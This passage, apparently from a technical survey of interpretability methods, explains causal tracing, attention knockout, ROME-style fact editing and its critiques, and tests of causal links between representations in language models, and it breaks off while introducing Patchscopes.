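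Geva and colleagues used CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts that Meng and colleagues had built, and kept the prompts each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject or to the other words in a sliding window of layers. The window covered nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28, a little under a fifth of each model's depth. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as a 60% drop.

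Blocking the subject positions in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions, which express the relation (what the prompt asks about the subject), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. Subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later.

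A further experiment on GPT-2 XL blocked the last position from attending to all but one of the subject tokens. The model usually still made the same prediction if the remaining token was the last subject token. If it was an earlier one, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This supports the special role of the last subject token without using noise.

Some of this drop in probability has little to do with the fact, however, because blocking attention to a prompt's first token substantially lowers the answer's probability whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking attention to the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. Blocking non-subject positions in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered the probability by less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. The two peaks remained in the same order, so the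 conclusion about timing is more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

### Where information sits and where it travels

Restoring a vector tests whether its contents are enough to bring back the answer, whichever later layers use them, while knockout tests whether the model needs to read from a position during certain layers. The two methods can therefore identify different layers without contradicting each other. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the vector at the last subject token has its largest effect at layer 15, but the restored information stays in the residual stream, and the last position can read it many layers later. The layers in which the last position reads the subject match the late site better than layer 15. At the late site, restoring attention worked best around layer 32.

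The two methods can also confirm each other's results when applied to the same movement of information. For example, *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) found that in an encoder that scores answer options, blocking the model from reading option names had the largest effect in layers 14 to 17, and restoring the states that had read those names worked from layer 16 onward.

A knockout can miss a real transfer because information can leak around the block. Blocking layers 20 to 28 leaves layers 1 to 19 open, so "downtown" may already have copied the city by layer 20, or it may copy it after layer 28. Information can also travel indirectly, if "in" attends to "Needle" and "downtown" then attends to "in". Geva and colleagues acknowledge the leak through earlier layers and give it as their reason for blocking a range of layers instead of one. They add that an attention connection that proves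 critical is still critical even if other information leaks past it. A small effect, however, is weak evidence that nothing moves.

Window size therefore affects what a knockout can find. Geva and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 21 layers and saw the same two peaks with almost all of them, though larger windows had stronger effects. The exception was a single-layer window on the relation positions in GPT-2 XL, which had no significant effect, possibly because several layers draw information from those positions. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a model that takes video, audio and text, windows of one or three layers gave small, noisy drops because information bypassed the blocked layers, while a window of 11 layers made the location less precise. The experiments therefore used seven layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) recommends smaller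 windows for smaller models.

Windows also distort traces near the ends of the network. With a ten-layer window, the score at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below layer 1, while the score at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 then looks more important than layers 1 to 4 merely because its window is larger. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that as the window shrank in GPT-J, the peaks for many facts moved outwards to the first and last layers. Researchers should check a peak at several window sizes before assigning it to a layer.

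### From the subject to the answer

Attention knockout shows at which layers information moves from the subject to the last position, but not what that information is. To find out what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer. They then took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They also measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token, well above the other positions they measured. The average of the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1%, so the model adds most of these associations as it processes the prompt.

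To find which sublayers add the subject's attributes, Geva and colleagues set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Removing early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30%. However, zero ablation is least trustworthy in the GPT-2 family, and the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers. They saw a similar pattern in GPT-J and when they measured attributes at other layers.

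When the lens was applied to the attention sublayers' outputs at the last position, the top token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries. For MLP outputs, the figure was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention outputs to 30.2%. When attention did produce the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. The heads therefore raised one attribute above hundreds of others rather than just copying the most prominent token from the subject.

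Some attention heads also appear to encode facts in their weights. For 30.2% of these events in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose output matrix, applied to the embedding of one of the subject's tokens, ranked the answer among the top ten. One such head linked "iPod" with "Apple". This differs from the view that MLPs hold the facts and attention only transports them.

In the resulting account, early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and attention in higher layers uses it to extract the right attribute from the subject. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the vector at "Needle" would come to contain associations such as Seattle, the vector at "downtown" would encode that a city should come next, and heads in the upper half of the network would promote "Seattle".

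When the attention sublayers were given an early version of the subject's vector, the rate at which they produced the answer fell by up to 50%, which supports the link between the first and last steps. Early versions of the vectors at other positions had less effect. The three steps describe an average, though, and even with all positions visible, attention did not produce the answer as its top token in almost a third of the queries.

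### Does a trace show where to edit?

If certain MLPs store a fact, changing their weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, partly to test this. It treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a store that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject. The method then searches for an output vector v that makes the model predict a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and changes the matrix so that k produces v:

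W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is computed from the keys of ordinary text and limits the damage to other associations. Substituting k into the first equation gives W_new k = v. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits at layer 18 generalised best to rephrased prompts. This location was close to the peak of the average trace, so Meng and colleagues took the result as confirmation that these MLPs store facts.

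Hase and colleagues pointed out that both curves were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the trace of an individual fact should help predict which layer is best for editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J with a five-layer window and edited each fact separately at nine layers. For many facts, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits within that range worked.

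They measured an edit's success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

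These percentages are less striking than they look because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the last layer's lower scores, which leaves little for a trace to explain. Scores on rephrased prompts leave more to explain, but adding the trace to the layer only raised the explained variance from 27.9% to 30.3%. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with zero ablation in place of noise, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

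Hase and colleagues then tried edits that were closer to what causal tracing measures. Three variants erased the true fact, strengthened it, or pushed the model towards the answer it gave when the subject was noised. A fourth, fact forcing, trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject. This variant closely resembles causal tracing, and it showed the strongest relationship between tracing effect and editing success. Even so, adding the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

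The finding undermines both choosing an edit layer for a fact from its trace and treating a successful edit as confirmation of a trace. Hase and colleagues note that it does not refute the claim that states at the early site carry factual information. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In their view, a trace shows where a forward pass carries information, which is a different matter from where an intervention can best change the output.

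The architecture makes this distinction plausible. ROME searches for a vector v that produces the new answer, and the residual stream carries that vector to every later layer. A strong enough addition at one layer can therefore outweigh what other layers contribute, including layers that store the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so, which resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. If this is right, a successful edit at a layer shows that the layer can produce the answer but not that it normally does.

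Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a stronger example of this problem, with truthfulness instead of facts. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a fixed direction to each selected head's output steered the model towards truthful answers much better than doing the same to random heads. But when they optimised the intervention for each set, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to the result of training all the heads' output matrices. They then optimised 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as the full set. None of the five had high probe accuracy. The experiment shows that even a highly successful edit may provide little evidence of where a behaviour normally comes from, although it does not test causal tracing, since the heads were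 selected with probes.

The relationship between tracing and editing also seems to vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In both models, three methods (tracing, a gradient-based method and MLP knockout) gave very similar results for which layers mattered. The correlation between tracing scores and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing scores and edit success can follow the same pattern across layers even when the trace of a particular fact does not predict how well edits to that fact will work.

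Traces of single facts can also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, and the Space Needle's to layer 18 or 14. These few examples suggest that it is risky to pick a single layer for a fact. Researchers who edit models still use average traces to choose a range of layers. *Circuit-Diff* edited the layers with the largest severing gap, and *Moir* (2026) selected the six consecutive layers with the highest total effect in each of six models, although instruction tuning had moved the peak in one Qwen model from layer 8 to layer 14.

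### Recall mixed with guessing

Both sweeps used prompts that the model completed correctly, on the assumption that a correct answer reflects recall. But a model can predict that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that earlier work had used for GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 probably let the model use such a shortcut, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them.

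The new datasets separate four kinds of prediction. In generic language modelling, the next word isn't a fact. A guess is a word of the right type, such as a city, that the model does not predict consistently when the question is rephrased. The heuristic predictions are confident answers about invented people, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything. These answers match a known bias, such as one based on the form of a name. Exact recall requires a correct, consistent answer about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut.

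The table shows GPT-2 XL results for 1,000 traced prompts of each kind and for attention knockout with nine-layer windows. Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the total effect to account for differences in how much probability the noise removed.

| Prediction | Where restoring states mattered most | Fall when the subject is blocked | Fall when other positions are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
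| Exact recall | Middle MLPs, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristic | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Guess | Late layers, last position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers, last position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly produced the early site that Meng and colleagues had found. But when Saynova and colleagues averaged the traces from 330 prompts with exact recall, 340 with heuristics and 330 with guesses, the result again showed a decisive role for middle MLPs at the last subject token. Two thirds of these prompts came from groups that did not show this pattern on their own. An average can therefore suggest one mechanism for a whole dataset when only a minority of the prompts show it.

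Middle MLPs matter more for exact recall in the separated data than in the mixture, which supports the original claim about recall but limits its scope. The three-step account needs more revision. The large effect of blocking the subject fits exact recall well, but the early effect of blocking other positions was stronger for guesses. Saynova and colleagues suggest that Geva and colleagues' results average over both kinds of prediction. Traces from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters supported the same conclusions.

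The four groups differ in more than mechanism. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 distinct facts, and the heuristic prompts concern people who don't exist. Saynova and colleagues also found that results within each group changed with the probability of the prediction, so confidence may explain part of the apparent difference between recall and guessing. They note that their filters let some questionable examples through. Even so, a small classifier could identify the kind of prediction from tracing effects with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. It is therefore worth grouping prompts by how the model probably reached its answer before averaging the results of a new trace.

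### Restoring several components at once

Averages can mislead across layers as well as across prompts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found two peaks in a diffusion language model when using a ten-layer window, one in early layers and one in layers 18 to 25. Tested one layer at a time, no MLP in either peak had an effect above about 0.03, so the late peak was a sum of small, redundant contributions. In the early layers, attention in layer 0 recovered 0.238 of the effect, the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, and together they recovered 0.943. The MLPs may depend on that attention layer, but these figures alone do not establish it, because the combined effect is less than the sum of the separate effects.

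A window only tests components in neighbouring layers, but the most important set may be scattered through the network. A set's joint effect can also differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced pairs of attention heads or MLP neurons in GPT-2 small and found that some pairs had a larger joint effect than the sum and others a smaller one. Testing every set is impossible for all but the smallest cases, since there are about 1.6 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 10 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads.

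Yan and colleagues therefore turned the choice into a continuous problem. They gave each component a value m between 0 and 1, and mixed its current state with its state from a second run on an altered prompt:

mixed state = (1 − m) × current state + m × state from the altered run

With m = 0 the component is untouched, and with m = 1 it is fully replaced. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together to maximise the effect on the output, minus a penalty:

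penalty = λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ m(1 − m)

The first term favours small sets. The second is largest at m = 0.5 and zero at m = 0 and m = 1, so it pushes each component either into the set or out of it. Yan and colleagues increase both penalties during the search and stop when few enough components have values above 0.5.

They compared this with two simpler searches. One ranks components by their individual effects and takes the highest. The other, a greedy search, adds components one at a time and retests all the remaining ones at each step. On a test of gender bias in GPT-2 medium, with 10% of the heads selected, the ranking gave an effect of 0.191, the greedy search 0.208 and the new method 0.203. The greedy search took almost six hours, while the new method took about a minute and a half. For factual recall, they searched the 4,608 MLP neurons of the small model DistilGPT2 for sets that most reduced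 the probability of the right answer when replaced with noised states. The joint search again did better than ranking single neurons, finding sets that reduced this probability more.

Meng and colleagues used denoising, but these experiments use noising, so the sets they find may not be enough to restore an answer. Maximising the effect may also favour spoofing over the loss of the fact itself, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best set.

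The choice of units also affects which components the method selects. When Yan and colleagues searched heads and individual neurons together, the method chose almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. It selected a mixture of heads and MLPs only when they grouped all the neurons in a layer into one component.

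## Testing whether a later representation depends on an earlier one

Sweeps, knockouts and joint searches identify states that affect the answer, but showing that these states form a causal chain requires separate tests of the links between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend disturbing one component whose role is known and measuring the intermediate quantities that should depend on it.

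In an example from neuroscience, neurons in a motor area of both brain hemispheres show activity that predicts a mouse's planned movement before it happens. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity pattern shifted and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either hemisphere could therefore maintain the plan, and an intact one could restore the other.

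### Four measurements for one link

Let A be the state at "Needle" in layer 10 and B the state at "downtown" in layer 30. A full test of the link takes four measurements:

1. Ablate A and measure the answer.
2. Ablate B and measure the answer.
3. Ablate A and measure B.
4. Ablate A, set B back to its clean value, and measure the answer.

The researcher needs a way to measure the information B is supposed to carry. One option is how far B lies along the direction from its average over many landmarks to its average on Seattle prompts. This "city signal" can be scaled so that it is 100% in the clean run and 0% for an average landmark.

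The table gives invented numbers for three cases, with the answer measured as a logit difference.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | True chain | Parallel routes | Partial chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the clean run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer with A ablated | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer with B ablated | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| City signal in B with A ablated | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer with A ablated and B restored | 4 | 2 | 3 |

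Ablating one state at a time gives identical results in all three cases. In the true chain, ablating A also wipes out the signal in B, and restoring B brings the answer back completely. With parallel routes, B keeps its full signal when A is gone, so there is nothing to restore. In the partial chain, A supplies half of B's signal and also contributes to the answer by another route. The share of A's effect that passes through B is

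share through B = (answer with A ablated and B restored − answer with A ablated) / (clean answer − answer with A ablated)

This gives 100% for the true chain, 0% for the parallel routes and (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 50% for the partial chain. In a real network, the effects rarely add up exactly, so the share depends somewhat on how the researcher ablates A.

The fourth measurement matters because B can depend on A in a way that doesn't affect the answer. Ablating A might remove from B the information that the Space Needle is a tower, while the prediction uses only the city. B would change and the probability of the correct answer would fall, but restoring B would not raise it again.

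Restoring B is informative only if it could have failed to bring back the answer. If B is the entire residual vector at the last position, late in the network, restoring it brings back almost any answer, whatever the damage. Restoring a narrower state, such as one head's output or one part of the vector, is a stricter test. In the third measurement, an ablation that produces an unnatural state can disturb B without removing anything B needs, so it helps to also ablate an unrelated state of similar size and check that B stays intact. B can also stay unchanged despite a link, because ablating one component can activate a dormant backup, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

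### A link tested in both directions

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) tested a link by restoring the later state and also by installing it alone. They built a 6.9-million-parameter language model whose modules can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the second module needs a message from the first.

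In one of their examples, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replaced the first module's message with one from another input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignored the message, it would answer "room". If it passed on an answer contained in the message, it would answer "kitchen". If it took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory, it would answer "hospital". Across four trained models and 2,048 cases, the second module gave the "hospital" type of answer 97% of the time.

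The hypothesis is that the message changes the second module's memory queries, which in turn change the answer. Restoring only the original queries while keeping the new message undid the effect on the answer in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. Inserting only the changed queries while keeping the original message reproduced the effect, also in 2,047 cases. The message therefore affects the answer almost entirely through the queries, although the architecture also allows it to influence the module's final state directly.

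This result is unusually clean because information can take only a few routes through the model, all of them known. He and Wu also applied their tests to a known interface in an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but in most language models the residual stream provides many more routes.

### Finding the interval between two months

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, tested a link inside a general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts describe a conference scheduled between, say, January 13 and March 13, add that this is the same time as between May 13 and, and stop there. The next word should be "July". If x, y and z are the three months, numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, then

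answer = z + (y − x), counting on from January after December

The prompt does not include the interval y − x, so the model must infer it from the first two months. The model's top prediction was correct for 62.2% of prompts, and the correct month was among its top three predictions for 85.4%. Arora and colleagues mainly report top-three accuracy, which would be 25% for random guesses.

They ran all 1,728 combinations of months, in ten versions with different names, nouns and dates. For each layer, they split the vector at the last token into parts:

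vector(x, y, z) = mean + h(x) + h(y) + h(z) + h(x, y) + h(y, z) + h(z, x) + h(x, y, z)

The mean is the average vector over all combinations of months. The term h(x) is the average vector for prompts with first month x, minus the mean. The pairwise term h(x, y) is the average for prompts with those first two months, minus the mean, h(x), and h(y). The three-way term h(x, y, z) is whatever remains, so the parts add up exactly to the original vector. Statisticians call this split a functional analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

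An interaction term captures effects that variables have only in combination. Suppose a number is 1 when two coin tosses match and 0 when they don't. Its average is 0.5 given either coin's result, so neither coin has an effect alone, and all the variation belongs to the pairwise term. Similarly, each first month occurs equally often with every interval, so anything that depends only on the interval averages out of h(x) and must appear in h(x, y). Anything that depends only on the correct answer must likewise appear in the three-way term.

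Arora and colleagues measured how closely h(x, y) follows the interval by calculating the share of its squared size that depends on the interval alone. A score of 1 would mean that January to March and June to August have exactly the same pairwise vector. They also calculated each term's energy fraction, which is its share of the total variation around the mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, the pairwise term followed the interval from early on, and its energy fraction peaked at layer 15. The three-way term had little structure until about layer 17. At layer 18 it became organised by the answer and its energy fraction rose sharply.

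They then tested which terms the model uses. To ablate a term, they subtracted it from the last token's vector at one layer and let the model continue. In the replacement experiment, they kept only the mean and one term of that vector.

| Term | Effect of ablating it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First and second months | Largest loss of accuracy at layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls |
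| All three months | Sharp loss after layer 17 | Little use before layer 17, but later accuracy can exceed the normal level |
| Second and third months, or third and first | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |

The pairwise term for the first two months contains no information about the third month, "May", yet the model reached normal accuracy when Arora and colleagues kept only this term and the mean at layer 15. Later layers must therefore have read "May" from its own position, which the intervention did not change. Because the model can recompute information in this way, they also ran a baseline that kept only the mean.

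Arora and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the interval itself or something else in the pairwise term. They averaged the pairwise vectors for each interval and added the difference between two of these averages to the last token's vector, which should lengthen the interval by a chosen number of months. The prediction moved towards the correspondingly later month, most strongly at layers 15 to 17. Vectors built the same way from the three-way term shifted the prediction from layer 18 onward.

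### The handoff near layer 18

These experiments show that the interval matters in earlier layers and the answer representation in later ones, but not whether the answer representation depends on the interval. To test this, Arora and colleagues subtracted the pairwise term for the first two months at layer 15, let the model run normally from there, and recomputed the whole decomposition at every later layer.

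At layer 18, the three-way term's energy fraction and its organisation by the answer no longer jumped as they usually do. This is direct evidence that the later representation depends on the earlier one.

Some of the organisation returned in later layers but never reached its normal level, and the energy fraction remained far below normal. The months were still intact at their own positions, so later layers may have reconstructed part of the interval from them. Another possible cause is self-repair, in which later components change their output in response to an ablation, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

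Arora and colleagues do not report restoring the three-way term after ablating the pairwise one, but their replacement experiment largely shows what would happen. All their interventions alter only the last position, which no earlier position can attend to. If a researcher ablated the pairwise term at layer 15 and later overwrote the last token's vector with the mean and the clean three-way term, the overwriting would remove every effect of the ablation. The rest of the run would be identical to the replacement run, in which accuracy matched or exceeded the normal level at late layers. So there is a complete route from the interval to the answer through the three-way term. A stricter test would add only the missing three-way term to the damaged vector, without repairing the rest of the damage.

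Subtracting an arbitrary pairwise term also probably wouldn't have prevented the three-way term from forming. Ablating either of the other two pairwise terms barely changed accuracy, whereas ablating the three-way term near the last layers brought accuracy close to chance, so the three-way term must have largely survived the removal of either pairwise term. However, the comparison isn't well matched, because the other two pairwise terms are smaller at layer 15 than the one for the first two months.

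Arora and colleagues repeated the ablation and replacement experiments in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using months, weekdays and musical notes, and also hours in the two Llama models. In every case the pairwise term mattered earlier than the three-way term, although the transition was more gradual in the Gemma models. They ran the handoff test only on months in Llama-3.1-8B, so the results for the other models show the same sequence of important states but don't yet show that the later state depends on the earlier one.

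### Structure that the model may not use

The other two pairwise terms also closely followed intervals, one from the second month to the third and the other from the third to the first. Neither interval helps with the task, and removing the terms did almost no harm. Arora and colleagues also used control prompts that listed three months and asked for the second. The pairwise terms could still follow the intervals there, although their energy fractions were small, and the three-way term stayed close to zero by both measures. Having several months in a prompt is apparently enough to organise the pairwise terms by interval.

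"Inert" has a limited meaning here, because subtracting h(y, z) removes the stored interaction between the second and third months from only one vector at one layer. The individual terms for those months remain, so later layers could compute the interaction again from them.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the same gap between structure and use in a task whose intermediate quantities are known. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. In ([{}]), for example, the curly bracket must close first, then the square one, then the round one. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed, and it alone determines which closing bracket is allowed. Sharma and colleagues also tracked depth, the number of brackets currently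 open, and distance, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the nesting forms.

A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. Probes decoded depth and distance less accurately, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head gave about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket.

The interventions separated the quantities much more sharply. In four harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, from almost perfect to nearly zero, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. Removing the decoded depth direction from the residual stream had no effect in these versions. In the base model, removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance had no effect either, although removing a random subspace of the same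 size lowered accuracy by 0.197. Activation patching located the retrieval in the second layer's attention. Restoring the clean vector at the closing bracket produced no recovery before that step and full recovery after it. As Sharma and colleagues note, the full recovery was guaranteed because the rest of the computation depends only on the restored vector, so the informative result is the lack of recovery just before that step.

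The knockout is strong evidence because it cuts the connection between two positions and leaves the state at the opening bracket intact. The evidence that the model ignores depth and distance is weaker. When Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from the head's queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, so the head does use these directions to find it. Removing the decoded top-of-stack direction from the residual stream also had only a small effect, even though the model certainly uses the top of the stack. This may be because the probes read the final layer's output, and removing a direction there is too late to affect the attention step.

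Removing a decoded direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a vector stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy and the researcher deletes that copy, the vector becomes (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy just as well. If the model also reads the second copy, the deletion doesn't affect its performance, even though it uses y.

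Jiang observed this in small models trained to report bracket depth. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the first layer of a transformer, a newly trained probe still recovered depth with perfect accuracy. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this more thorough deletion reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Jiang's bracket models had to output depth, so their use of it does not imply that the models trained by Sharma and colleagues also use it. However, Jiang's results show that a near-zero drop after deleting one direction cannot settle whether a model uses depth. A researcher should first train a new probe on the altered states to check that the information is gone.

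The bracket results also come from very small models solving a task that depends on retrieving a single token. In one additional training run, the model reached similar accuracy but retrieved the token in the first layer instead of the second. In a similar experiment on subject–verb agreement, blocking one attention connection reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs, while in the fourth the transfer was spread over both layers.

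### Total and direct dependence between layers

The same question can be asked of whole layers. Suppose layer 12 reads something that layer 9 wrote, and layer 9 computed it from the output of layer 5. Layer 12 then depends on layer 5 in total but not directly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of dependence. Write h(s) for the residual vectors after source layer s, and c(s) for what that layer adds:

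c(s) = h(s) − h(s−1)

For total dependence, they skip the source layer and let all later layers run on the changed stream:

h̃(s) = h(s−1)

For direct dependence, they take the states of an intact run and subtract the source layer's contribution from the input of one later layer l:

input to layer l = h(l−1) − c(s)

They then recompute only layer l. The layers between s and l keep their original outputs, so the change can reach layer l only through its own reading of c(s). In both cases, they compare what layer l adds before and after the intervention:

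D(s, l) = ‖c(l) − c̃(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

Here c̃(l) is the layer's contribution after the intervention. If D is 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the layer's normal contribution. In the example with layers 5, 9 and 12, skipping layer 5 would change layer 12's contribution, but subtracting layer 5's contribution only from layer 12's input would not. Path patching separates direct from indirect effects in a similar way for individual components such as attention heads.

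In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heat maps show the largest disturbances when the source is a middle layer, for both total and direct dependence. The middle layers also had the strongest influence when Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only during prompt processing and measured later layers during generation. The pattern was qualitatively similar in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, though broader and more variable in Gemma.

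Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, had earlier used both interventions on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the second-half layers were just as important for the next-token prediction, so they seem to refine it largely independently of one another. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers with a strong direct dependence were not always close together.

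D measures any change in a layer's output, whether or not the change affects the answer, so a large D does not establish that the dependence matters for the answer. Both interventions also remove the whole of c(s), including the average part that is the same for every prompt, which is the main weakness of zero ablation too. Subtraction also gives the later layer a mismatched input, which lacks layer s's contribution but still contains everything other layers computed from it. Because each sublayer normalises its input, removing one large vector changes the scale of all the others.

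Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, avoid some of these problems in a test of direct dependence for single MLP neurons. They keep a small set of a neuron's inputs from earlier layers and set the rest to their averages instead of removing them. They also keep the normalisation factor from the intact run and do not let the change spread to other neurons. To choose the inputs, they score each earlier component by

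relevance = (w · u)² × variance of the component's activation

where w is the vector of weights with which the neuron reads the stream, and u is the direction in which the earlier component writes. A component scores highly if it writes in a direction the neuron reads and if its activity varies from one input to another.

Across four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping about 10% of the inputs preserved the neurons' activity well. Immediately preceding layers usually supplied a disproportionate share of the selected inputs, though some earlier layers also contributed widely. When Knittel and Pfister restricted the inputs of all MLP neurons at once and let the errors accumulate through the network, moderate restriction barely changed how well the models predicted text. The selected inputs are thus enough to maintain each neuron's activity, but the experiment does not show that they are necessary,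 since other sets might work equally well.

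## Moving a representation to a different layer

Most of the experiments so far returned a state to the layer it came from. In cross-layer patching, the researcher takes a state from a source layer l, inserts it at a different target layer l*, and lets the model continue:

h(i*, l*) ← h(i, l)

A sweep repeats this for many pairs of layers. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 pairs, including those where l and l* are the same.

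Researchers can move a representation to a different layer because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Suppose a researcher inserts the layer 20 state at "Needle" into layer 5 of a corrupted run, and the model predicts "Seattle" again. This shows that the layers above 5 can use that state, but not that they normally do, since in an ordinary run layer 6 never receives a vector from layer 20.

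If the patch fails, the state may lack the information or hold it in a form that the next layers cannot use. The model may also have already finished the step that needed the information. For example, a state inserted at "Needle" in layer 40 comes too late if attention has moved all the relevant information from "Needle" to "downtown" by layer 35.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) tested audio language models by taking the source state from a successful prompt, at the layer where a probe was most accurate, and inserting it into a failed prompt. Inserting it eight layers lower improved results by at most 7 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the acoustic information is mainly in the middle and upper layers. But the inserted vector was the same at every target layer, so its contents cannot explain why it worked better at some of them, and a mismatch in format fits the result just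 as well.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned cross-layer patching into a general recipe. The researcher chooses a source prompt, a position i and a layer l, and saves the state there. An optional function f transforms the state, for example to translate between the formats of two layers or two models. The researcher then chooses a target prompt, a position i* and a layer l*, and inserts the result:

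h_target(i*, l*) ← f(h_source(i, l))

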